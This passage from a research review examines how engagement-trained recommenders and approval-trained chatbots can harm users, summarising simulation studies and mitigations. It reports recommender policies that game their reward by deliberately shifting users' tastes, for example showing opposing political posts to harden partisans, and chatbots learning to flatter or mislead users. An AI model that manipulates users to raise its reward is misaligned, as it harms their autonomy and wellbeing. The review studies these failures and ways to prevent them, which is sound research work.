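Longer-lasting interest raises both T and S, while a stronger pull raises T and lowers S. For example, two feeds might both have v̄ = 3 and W = 1. The first has q = 5/6 and no pull, so its average session lasts six items and is worth 12 to the user. The second has q = 0.5 and p = 0.8. Its average session also lasts six items, but the user wanted only two of them, and the session is worth nothing to her overall.

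Now suppose the platform can change only how strongly the second feed pulls the user to continue. With no pull, sessions average two items and are worth 4. At p = 0.5 they average three items and are worth 3, and at p = 0.75 they average five and are worth 1. Engagement peaks at p = 0.8, where the user gains nothing. With any stronger pull she would lose by visiting, so she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull varies, maximising engagement always leaves the user with zero net utility. A platform that ran A/B tests as it increased the pull would see sessions grow steadily until people abruptly quit.

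Some pull can be good for the user if it comes with better content. For example, a livelier presenter can make a lecture both harder to leave and more enjoyable. If v̄ in the second feed rises with the pull and equals 3 + p, the user does best at p ≈ 0.29, where a session is worth 4.17. But engagement keeps rising until p ≈ 0.85, where her gain is again zero.

The main theorem applies to any set of content the platform might choose from. If the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available, then it either has a stronger pull, or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second case can occur even if the user has no impulsive self. For example, a repair tutorial stretched over five videos gets more viewing than a good two-video version. If each video is worth 1.5 to her in the long version and 3 in the short one, then after subtracting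 1 per video, she gains 2.5 from the long version and 4 from the short one.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement gives the user close to the best possible result when no item is very tempting and all items are about equally valuable. The same metric can therefore work well for one type of content and badly for another, and designers can't tell from session lengths alone which type their platform has.

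The model assumes that items are independent draws, that the feed doesn't adapt to the user during a session, and that past use doesn't alter future enjoyment, as it would with an addictive drug. Utility here means what the user's reflective self values, which is closest to what the user would endorse on reflection, and doesn't measure sleep or mood.

### What else the person could be doing

If clicks mislead, recommending whatever is best for people can also fail, because they may not watch it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) illustrates this with a story about one author, who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

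Their model scores each option for each user on enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two scores. The user can always choose an outside option, such as another app or going to bed. In this invented example, enrichment has a weight of 0.4 and temptation has a weight of 0.6.

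| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Prank clips | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Outside option: another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Outside option: exam revision | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |

If the user's alternative is the other app, the service's best choice is to recommend the drama alone, which gives her an enrichment of 6. If it recommends only the documentary, she leaves for the other app and gets 1. If it offers the drama and the prank clips together, she picks the clips and gets 2. But if she would otherwise be revising for an exam, the drama draws her away from something worth 9, so the service should recommend nothing tempting enough to interrupt her.

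Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is "locally greedy". In each round, the service recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user chooses something else. Since the best strategy looks only one round ahead, planning further ahead has no benefit in this model once the reward is right.

The proof assumes that the service knows every enrichment and temptation score, including those of the outside options, and how likely each outside option is to be available. In practice it must estimate them. Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards, assuming that ratings give more weight to enrichment than choices do. Their method beat competing ones on simulated users and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They expect it to suit video services better than social feeds,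 where people see a post almost as soon as the service recommends it.

Clicks can also mislead when users have no inner conflict. Suppose most customers of a film service like popular films, while a minority love silent films but will watch a popular one if the service offers nothing else. If the service shows only popular films, both groups will watch them, and the service will never learn who prefers silent films. Showing everyone a mixture at first might reduce viewings, but customers' choices would reveal their tastes, and the service could use that knowledge for as long as they stayed.

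Some benefits never show up in anyone's choices. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes a recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so more of one eventually means less of another. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality because the other two are hard to measure.

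If the feed starts with about 7.1 units each of diversity and wellbeing and none of the measured pair, the total value is 14.1. Shifting toward the measured pair raises the total to a maximum of 20, with 5 units of all four. Shifting all the way brings it back to 14.1, with no diversity or wellbeing left. Early tests of such a reward would look good because the reward and the total value rise together at first.

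### Inferring value from return visits

Session data can't separate value from pull, so Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back. In their model, each session temporarily raises the rate at which the user visits. Part of the increase comes from impulse and fades quickly. The rest comes from the value of the session and fades slowly. The visit rate at time t is

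λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′)) ]

The sum runs over past visits at times t′, and μ is the visit rate without any recent sessions. α₁ and α₂ are the expected numbers of further visits that a session triggers through impulse and through value, and both depend on what the user saw. β₁ and β₂ set how fast each effect fades. β₁ is larger, so the impulse effect fades faster. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and also use it for earthquakes, which trigger aftershocks in a similar way.

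Agarwal and colleagues use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 in most of their tests. If α₁ and α₂ are equal, impulse is four times as strong as value at first, but only a fifth as strong after one unit of time. The researchers prove that the pattern of visits is enough to recover both effects if the two fade at different rates and some technical conditions hold. The service can then rank items by estimated value alone. In tests on synthetic data, ranking this way achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by impulse and value combined achieved about half as much when the two were even slightly opposed.

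These results come from data the model generated, and the method needs a lot of it. One test used more than a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a real person about 280 years at ten visits a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike. The proof also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. Any feed that responds to how often someone visits, as a retention-trained feed would, breaks this assumption.

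A more basic problem is that the method separates an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow one is value. When they made the two effects fade at the same rate, the estimates of what the user valued became very inaccurate. If compulsion lasted longer than value, the method would presumably still find two effects but mistake each for the other. They acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction and that people may keep returning to a service that isn't meeting their goals, but they cite studies that found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention.

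Agarwal and colleagues use return visits as evidence of value. Rewarding a system for the visits themselves is riskier, even within their model. Suppose a useful session triggers 0.1 further visits through impulse and 0.4 through value, while a moreish session triggers 0.3 and 0.1. Over the long run, the useful session brings more visits (0.5 versus 0.4). But if the service counts only visits in the first half unit of time, the moreish session brings more (0.30 versus 0.24), because impulsive visits come sooner. If the moreish session triggered 0.45 visits through impulse, it would bring more visits no matter how long the service counted them.

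### Is coming back a considered choice?

The case for retention is that people decide whether to open an app before its content can hook them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, rearranging the formula for S shows that a user visits whenever W is less than the average value she gets per item over the whole session, including the items she watches only because she is hooked. That average is 3 for the first of the two six-item feeds and 1 for the second. If W, the value of her alternatives, varies evenly between 0 and 3 from one evening to the next, she opens the first feed every evening and the second on only one evening in three, so the frequency of her visits distinguishes the two feeds even though average session length can't.

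Other models assume that satisfaction drives return visits. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), the rate of visits rises when recommendations are useful enough and falls when they aren't, and long sessions reduce the user's interest. Zou and colleagues tested FeedRec on simulated users who came back sooner when they were more satisfied. These models can show what follows from the assumption, but they aren't evidence for it.

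Even if the user chooses every visit deliberately, a visit shows only that she expects it to be at least as good as her alternatives, not how much better. If W is always 1, she returns every evening to both feeds, although one gives her 12 and the other nothing. Retention would then stay perfect until she quit, even as the platform increased the pull.

Prompts weaken the argument further, because they can bring people in before they have thought about whether to visit. Agarwal and colleagues give checking a phone for notifications as an example of an impulsive act. Kleinberg and colleagues say the same of videos that friends share through other services, since the reflective self never gets to refuse the visit. On an evening when her alternative is worth 1.5 per item, the user in their model would avoid the moreish feed. If a notification gets her to watch the first video anyway, she leaves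 as soon as she is free to choose. By then she has watched five videos on average, at a net loss of 2.5, but the retention metric counts the visit as a success.

Habit can have the same effect without a prompt. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) notes that habits persist even when better options exist. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who act partly from habit and partly from planning. When the recommender maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into addiction-like use, while those for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left. The users who kept coming back were mainly those acting against their long-term interests. The researchers built the harm from prolonged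 use into the simulation, so it shows that habit can produce this pattern, but not how common it is. If a policy also creates the habit, it is changing the user, as in the theory of user tampering.

Social obligation is a different problem because the choice to return may be entirely deliberate. Suppose each person in a group of friends would value an evening at 3 if they all met in person, at 2 if they were all on an app, and at 1 if they stayed off the app while the others used it. Once the others are on the app, each friend has a good reason to return, yet all would prefer to meet in person. Agarwal and colleagues' model can't represent this because it treats each person's visits as independent of everyone else's.

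A lack of alternatives also raises retention. When the user's alternative is worth 1.5 per item, she ignores the moreish feed and gets 9 in the time that six items would take. If her sports club closes and the alternative falls to 0.5, she visits the feed every evening and gets 6 in the same time. Returning is the right choice, because staying away would give her only 3. Her visits have therefore risen from none to one every evening, even though what she gets has fallen from 9 to 6.

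Return visits are therefore better evidence of value than session length when people come back unprompted and their alternatives stay much the same. Retention is less reliable as a reward, because a system trained to increase return visits will do whatever brings people back most easily, which may be sending more prompts rather than offering better content.

### Telling a valued visit from a compulsive one

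A service can learn a good deal by asking people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. In the feed with no pull, each item adds 2 to a session's value, so a ten-item session is worth 20. In the moreish feed, two-item sessions are worth about 2.2 on average, six-item sessions 0.9 and ten-item sessions −2.3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that value eventually falls with session length whenever the pull p is greater than q, and eventually rises when q is greater. Satisfaction that rises and then falls as sessions get longer suggests content that is good but hard to stop watching.

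They also suggest asking people how long they meant to stay. Users of the moreish feed would report wanting two items and watching six. This gap is useful for diagnosis, but minimizing it is a poor goal because someone who never visits has no regretted time. In the example where content improves as the pull increases, the user is best off with a small amount of regretted viewing.

Interrupting a session provides evidence that doesn't depend on self-reports. If a pause after every item always returned control to the reflective self, average sessions would fall from six items to two in the moreish feed and stay at six in the other. Autoplay should have the opposite effect, so a type of video that gains unusually many views from it probably has a strong pull. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if more people choose to add break reminders to their feeds as engagement rises, the extra engagement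 probably leaves users worse off.

These tests concern what happens after someone arrives. To find out why people came, a service could turn off prompts for a random group of users. A fall in visits wouldn't by itself show that the lost visits were compulsive, since a reminder about a friend's message can also bring someone back for something they value. The service would also need to ask whether people felt they had missed anything, and compare their satisfaction with prompted and unprompted visits.

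If a random group gets noticeably worse recommendations for several weeks, people who come for the content should gradually visit less, while people who come out of habit should visit about as often as before. But people who have no good alternative, or whose friends are all on the service, may also keep visiting. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each person would do instead, which Uğurel and Yabe point out nobody can observe directly for someone who has already followed a recommendation. An experiment that keeps a random group away from the service can estimate this on average, if it measures how people's time away went as well as how soon they returned.

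## Experiments with simulated users of recommenders

A researcher can read a simulated user's tastes directly, hold them fixed, or rerun the same session with a different feed, none of which is possible with a real person. Simulations can therefore test whether ordinary training finds the policies that increase reward by changing the user, a question the theory leaves open. They can also test proposed safeguards in a setting where everything about the user is known.

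### Opposing posts first

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to choose 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each click earned a reward of 1. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click on the last post counted for about 97 per cent of a click on the first. Each session began with one of five users, picked at random. The recommender's input did not identify the user and consisted only of how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked.

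The users differed in how likely they were to click a post from each source at the start:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

As in the earlier worked example, opposing posts hardened left-wing and right-wing users, with the same ceiling of 0.75. Here, however, the multiplying factor was random and averaged more than 1. No post could change the centrist user.

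Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates Q, the long-run value of each action in each state, and updates the estimate after every step. They stored the estimates in a table, which was feasible because the counts of posts and clicks allow only about 1.9 million states. Commercial systems have far too many states for a table, so they usually approximate Q with a neural network, a method called deep Q-learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans preferred the table because that version provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even if a tampering one earned more reward. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about which policy is best in this small simulation than about which policy a commercial system would learn.

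The researchers ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each simulated user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks indicated what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked but which hardened their views. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked more often. With right-wing users, the policy followed the same pattern with left and right reversed.

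The centrist mostly got centrist posts throughout. This user is a rough control, because the policy withheld the low-reward posts from the one person whose views they couldn't harden. If those posts had been a quirk of training, the centrist might well have received them too. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not part of training. Two of them held more extreme views than any of the original five, and two were partisans with very little interest in centrist posts.

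### Similar rewards, different policies

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained policy with a simple baseline that shows random posts for the first third of the session, then keeps recommending from whichever source has the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned a similar total reward. Yet when they repeated the training several times, it kept producing the tampering policy, with only small variations.

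The similar totals suggest that a designer who knew about both policies could choose the baseline and lose few clicks. But the repeated training shows that a nearly equal alternative doesn't protect users. Training compares policies only by reward, so a method that converges on the best policy will choose the one with the higher reward even if the difference is small. Nobody would notice the problem from the totals either, since the two policies differ mainly in the order of the posts.

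The baseline also hardens partisans, because about a third of its random posts come from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that such a policy may make a handful of polarising recommendations by chance. With the factor of 1.1 from the earlier worked example, ten random posts would raise a strong partisan's chance of clicking their own side's posts from 0.40 to about 0.55 on average. Some of the baseline's reward therefore comes from the same influence, so we can't tell from the similar totals how much reward a recommender could get without changing people's views. Avoiding this influence entirely might reduce reward by more than the comparison suggests.

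### Neural networks and learned models of users

Kasirzadeh and Evans call for someone to repeat their experiment using deep Q-learning. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a similar result from a different deep learning method in another simulated world. In that world, users' tastes and items are both represented as directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. At each step, the recommender offers one of six mixes of content, and the user picks an item from it.

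All users start with tastes near 130°. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are close to 80°, and much less randomly when they are close to 270°. Less random choices fit users' tastes better, which counts as more engagement. A recommender therefore gets the most engagement by moving users' tastes to 270°, about 140° from where they started.

Carroll and colleagues adapted a model from economics in which people drift toward tastes they expect they can satisfy. The simulated users form these expectations from the feed, so after seeing a lot of one kind of item, they expect more of it and their tastes shift toward it.

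Carroll and colleagues trained four policies with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The long-horizon policies had γ = 0.99 and the myopic ones had γ = 0. Two of the four also had a penalty for changing users' tastes. The table shows total scores for the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, with each column based on different tastes.

| Policy | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
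|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31 per cent, from 5.71 to 7.49, which a company that measured only engagement would have recorded as a clear improvement. But the score under users' initial tastes fell from 1.99 to −0.08, so the items matched those tastes no better than items drawn at random. The policy had shifted users' tastes into a single region and was recommending items that matched their new tastes well.

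In these runs, the recommender trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would more likely build a model of its users from old logs. To imitate this, Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 ten-step histories and used 7,500 of them to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict what users would choose. They then trained new policies using the transformer to simulate users, and tested those policies on the original simulated users.

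The long-horizon policy trained this way reached an engagement of 6.40, compared with 7.49 for the policy trained directly on the users. Its score under initial tastes was −1.24, compared with −0.08. Errors in the user model reduced the policy's engagement somewhat, but it still moved users away from their original tastes.

This weakens the objection that old logs contain too little evidence for a system to learn such a strategy, but doesn't remove it, because these logs were unusually informative. Half the histories came from a policy that picked at random among 72 kinds of feed, and the other half from one that mostly showed an even mix of everything. Logs from a service that mainly shows people what they already click would contain far fewer unusual feeds.

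The transformer could also help a company check a policy before launch, but its estimates need caution. When Carroll and colleagues used it to evaluate the long-horizon policy trained on the users, it made the policy look much safer than it was. It estimated a score of 1.28 under users' initial tastes, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 under the tastes they would have had after a random feed, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the policies in the right order overall, so a company could use it to choose between policies but not to decide whether the best one is acceptable.

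### Feeds that don't plan ahead

The myopic policy also shifted users' tastes in this simulation, though less than the long-horizon policy did. It gathered them in the same region, but less tightly, and the items it recommended scored only 1.99 under users' initial tastes, compared with 5.71 under the tastes they had by then. The policy got no credit for later engagement, so it had no incentive to shift tastes. The shift occurred because the simulated users adapt to whatever they see, and a feed that concentrates on the most engaging content draws them toward it.

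Shortening the horizon may not even produce a myopic policy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this failure in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, which introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift". They call an incentive hidden if a learner doesn't respond to it, however much training the learner gets. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

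Krueger and colleagues' main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Constant defection therefore earns −0.5 per round, and constant cooperation earns 0. The researchers trained agents on immediate reward only, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Cooperating in this game resembles showing an opposing post, because the agent gives up reward now to improve its situation later.

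With ordinary training, the agents defected as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many learners at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated as if they planned ahead, although each one still learned only from immediate reward. An agent that cooperated was more likely to be copied because it was benefiting from its earlier cooperation when the selection took place.

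Cooperation survived even when selection took place after every round, which leaves no time between selections for an agent to benefit from having cooperated. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. For example, a single defector among cooperators earns 0.5 in its first round, when everyone else earns 0, but then falls behind them because it earns −0.5 in every later round.

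The same correlation can mislead Q-learning with γ = 0 even without a population. When the researchers gave the agent a made-up memory of defecting with a poor result and started it as though it had just cooperated, it kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without this contrived start, it always learned to defect. The failure therefore has little practical importance, but it shows that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee a policy that ignores the future.

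Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current reader will click, and the service displays that article at the top. Seeing an article makes that type of reader more interested in its topic, and readers who like the top article visit more often. Although the network is an ordinary click predictor with no reinforcement learning, after a few hundred steps a single type of reader usually accounted for almost all the visits.

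Population-based training made these changes larger. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 predictors, each with its own copy of the readership, and selected the most accurate ones every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The larger changes could have been a side effect of better predictions, so the researchers compared predictors at the same level of accuracy. Predictors that had gone through selection caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60 per cent, but less when it was below. The researchers infer that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive.

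This result could matter for companies that never use reinforcement learning. A company that tests several versions of its ranking model on separate groups of users, and keeps the one with the best figures after a few weeks, selects in much the same way. A version that happens to make its users easier to please would have an advantage. The selection would be far weaker than in the simulation, though, because a company compares fewer versions, less often.

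Livella and colleagues also studied a recommender that doesn't plan ahead. Their simulated users, who act partly from habit and partly from planning, value an action at

Q = β × Q(planning) + (1 − β) × Q(habit)

where a lower β makes the user more impulsive. Users can pursue healthy goals, wait, or use the feed. A brief visit has a 50 per cent chance of turning into a long one, and long use can have harmful after-effects. The recommender is a bandit that gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it.

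Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user. Besides the addiction-like use and gradual departures described earlier, they found that users rarely developed moderate use, in which they alternate between the feed and healthy activities. The recommender didn't need a long horizon to produce these patterns, because they arose from its learning which items users accepted and from the users' own habits.

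### Moving learners between populations

Selection favors learners that give up reward now to gain more from their users later. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this advantage with context swapping, which runs several learners in parallel copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its copy, the benefit goes to the next learner that arrives there, which competes with it in the next selection.

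This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell close to the level seen under ordinary training, although small populations with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. No Q-learning run ended in mostly cooperative play.

Swapping predictors between copies of the readership didn't work in the simulated news service. The copies start out identical but diverge as each predictor changes its readers, so a predictor that later moves to another copy serves readers whose interests it hasn't learned. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no selection, and had little effect on the changes in readers when there was. Farquhar and colleagues later ran the same simulation and found that swapping reduced the change in readers' interests at first. But it eventually made the predictors more accurate, and interests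 ended up changing more than they did without swapping. An accurate predictor shows people the same topics more often, which in this simulation strengthens their interest in those topics.

### Planning as though tastes can't change

Path-specific objectives give an agent no credit for effects that pass through a protected part of the world. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate them with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push this person into a river, which earns no reward itself but clears the path.

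An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective that protects the person's position evaluates each plan as though the person were still on the path. It gains nothing by pushing them, because the short path would still appear blocked, so it takes the long path and gets a reward of 1. In this example, a designer could instead have added a large penalty for pushing people into rivers. The method is for cases where designers can't write down which outcomes are good, as with someone's political views.

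The agent can still respond to changes it didn't plan. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that acts at random 10 per cent of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid such accidents.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the recommender in Krueger and colleagues' news service. They changed population-based training so that it scored each predictor as though it hadn't affected its readers' interests. This requires an estimate of what those interests would otherwise have been, and they tried three. The first kept interests at their starting values, the second simulated how they would have developed under random recommendations, and the third assumed that each reader's favourite topic would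 become slightly more popular at every step.

All three versions slowed the change in interests by a similar amount, though random recommendations worked slightly better than the others. Training took less than 15 per cent longer, and accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the predictors could perform well without exploiting their influence.

The readers' interests still changed. They changed somewhat even under completely random recommendations, because these readers become more interested in whatever they see. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the readers' interests aren't stable, so removing the incentive isn't enough to make the system safe.

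The researchers also chose not to protect loyalty, meaning how often each type of reader visits, because they reasoned that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. As they intended, the mix of readers changed as quickly as before. But in this simulation, a predictor can also become more accurate by losing readers who are hard to predict, and the new objective left that incentive in place. Someone has to decide which effects on people are legitimate before applying the method, and different decisions would give different results.

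Applying it to real people raises a further problem. To value a post, the designer needs to know how someone would respond later if they had seen that post but their tastes had developed as though they had seen another. Nobody can observe that combination, and Farquhar and colleagues note that even a perfect experiment can't measure it for effects over more than one step. A programmer can set a simulated user's tastes to any value and see the response, but a company with real users would have to rely on a model of them.

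### Penalties for shifting tastes

Carroll and colleagues kept the long horizon but added the effect on tastes to the reward. They assume that designers can rarely say which changes in a person are good, but may be able to name a few that are probably acceptable, which Carroll and colleagues call safe shifts. A policy scores well when it leads people to choose items they would also have liked if their tastes had developed in one of these safe ways.

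The researchers used two baselines for safe shifts. In the first, tastes don't change, and in the second, tastes change as they would under a feed of random items, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. The penalised reward adds three scores with equal weight, which measure how well the chosen items match the user's current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had under the random feed.

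With this reward, the long-horizon policy's score rose from −0.08 to 6.21 under initial tastes and from −1.09 to 4.57 under the random-feed tastes. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the 5.71 of the plain myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a business would notice it. Some loss is unavoidable, since the penalty is meant to remove engagement that comes from changing people's tastes. A penalised policy trained against the transformer did about as well, with an engagement of 5.48 and a score of 5.61 under initial tastes.

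Using initial tastes as the baseline can lock users into them, as can the initial-reward objective discussed earlier. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude. In their results, the penalised policy's items matched users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their tastes at the time (5.28), which suggests that the feed kept catering to old tastes after they had begun to change.

The random feed allows for change, but it's a questionable standard for what is natural. Carroll and colleagues ideally want to know how tastes would develop if a person could see everything available and choose freely. They use random items as a practical substitute because a random feed has no goal. But if most uploads to a service were spam or celebrity gossip, a random feed would still shape people's tastes, and few would call the result natural. In the simulation, the random feed moved tastes mainly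 toward 80° and the unpenalised policies moved them to the other side of the circle, but nothing in the model makes either place better for the user.

Both baselines are also deliberately cautious. The penalty would discourage a welcome discovery as strongly as a harmful change of the same size. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat a large departure from safe shifts as a reason to investigate a policy, not as proof that it harms people.

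Their overall ranking of the policies needs similar caution. They add the table's three columns and treat the sum as a better indication of value than any single column. By that measure the penalised long-horizon policy comes first (16.05), followed by the penalised myopic policy (12.90), the plain myopic policy (9.69) and the plain long-horizon policy (6.33). But the sum is also the reward on which they trained the penalised policies, so the high totals show that training succeeded in raising that reward. Whether users are better off depends on whether the baselines are good ones.

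### Rewarding time away

Livella and colleagues tried to limit how long people stay, whereas the penalties above concern what people like. They gave their recommender a second module that earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use becomes prolonged. The first module still earns a point for each accepted recommendation.

When the two modules learned separately, fewer users became addicted, but many eventually stopped using the service. The second module's reward is also a proxy, and it is high for a user who never comes back. Results improved when the first module learned more slowly, which gave the second more chance to discourage long sessions. They improved further when both modules learned from every interaction. Balanced use became more stable, and addiction fell substantially for every kind of user. The effect held when the researchers increased the number of items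 from 4 to 16.

Livella and colleagues say the paired system achieved this without sacrificing engagement. Some users remained addicted under difficult conditions. Their short conference paper describes the results in words, without effect sizes, so it's hard to judge how many users the system helped or how close engagement came to the original recommender's level.

### The influence built into the users

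In all these studies, the policy exploits an influence that the researchers built into the simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing posts harden partisans, and their recommender learned to show opposing posts. Krueger and colleagues made readers more interested in whatever appeared at the top of the page, and they stress that their service changes its readers by construction. Livella and colleagues set how often a brief visit becomes a long one. Carroll and colleagues say they set up their simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and that real services may not have this property.

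In making these choices, Kasirzadeh and Evans drew on experiments about exposure to opposing views, and Krueger and colleagues drew on evidence that people are more likely to believe a news story they have seen before. Such studies suggest the direction of an effect, but a policy's best strategy also depends on the effect's size and how long it lasts. The simulated partisans never soften once their views have hardened, and nothing outside the feed influences them, though real users talk to friends, read other news and forget much of what they see.

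The simulations also make the strategy easy to find. The recommenders choose among three political sources, six mixes of content or ten topics, and can train on as many simulated users as necessary. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest testing longer sessions, more sources, and users whose views also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Each change would make it harder for a system to learn that an early post led to a much later click.

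Even when an algorithm always finds the best policy, that policy depends on the numbers the programmer chooses. If the hardening factor in the earlier worked example were 1.01 instead of 1.1, opposing posts would not increase the total reward within the 30-step session, and the same algorithm would learn to show agreeable posts from the start.

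## Experiments with chatbots trained on user approval

Unlike a recommender, which picks from existing items, a chatbot writes its own replies, so it can flatter, reassure or mislead a particular user in words that no designer chose. Training on that user's approval can make such replies more common. The evidence comes from live tests with real users, which mostly measured engagement, and from experiments that looked for harm directly, mostly with simulated users.

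### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the reward comes from someone's response to that reply. Developers usually begin by paying annotators to compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, following written guidelines. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then train the chatbot further to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

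Users of a live chatbot normally see one reply at a time, so they don't compare replies. The developer can instead label each reply by whether it got a thumbs-up and train the reward model to predict that label. Labels can also be based on conversation length, so that a reply might count as good if the user then sent at least two more messages. Return visits are harder to use because they are difficult to credit to one reply, just as they are to one recommendation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, list next-day returns as a possible signal but warn that very long-term signals are much harder to model.

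Unlike outside annotators, users have a stake in the conversations they rate. A person who hopes to hear that one more cigarette won't matter may well reward a chatbot for agreeing. Users also can't always check what the chatbot did on their behalf. The chatbot often knows something about them, from the conversation or from stored notes, so it can learn which tricks work on which users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

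### Chai's live tests

Chai Research ran an early public test with real users on its app, which offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the app's logs. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of requesting a different one, and a third whether both would happen.

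For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app displayed the one with the highest predicted reward. This method, best-of-N selection with N = 4, involves no retraining. It changes what users see much as training would, but it can only choose among replies the chatbot already writes.

Irvine and colleagues then ran A/B tests against the same chatbot without a reward model. Tests of conversation length, measured in user messages per session, ran for at least twelve hours. To measure retention, they followed new users for thirty days. The table shows the relative changes in one thirty-day test.

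| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward aimed at longer conversations lengthened them most but did least for retention. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the ranking is probably right but not certain. The ranking fits the earlier argument that session length and return visits measure different things. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a related pattern, though only a correlation, among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. Users with the longest conversations started fewer of them, and those who came back most often had shorter ones.

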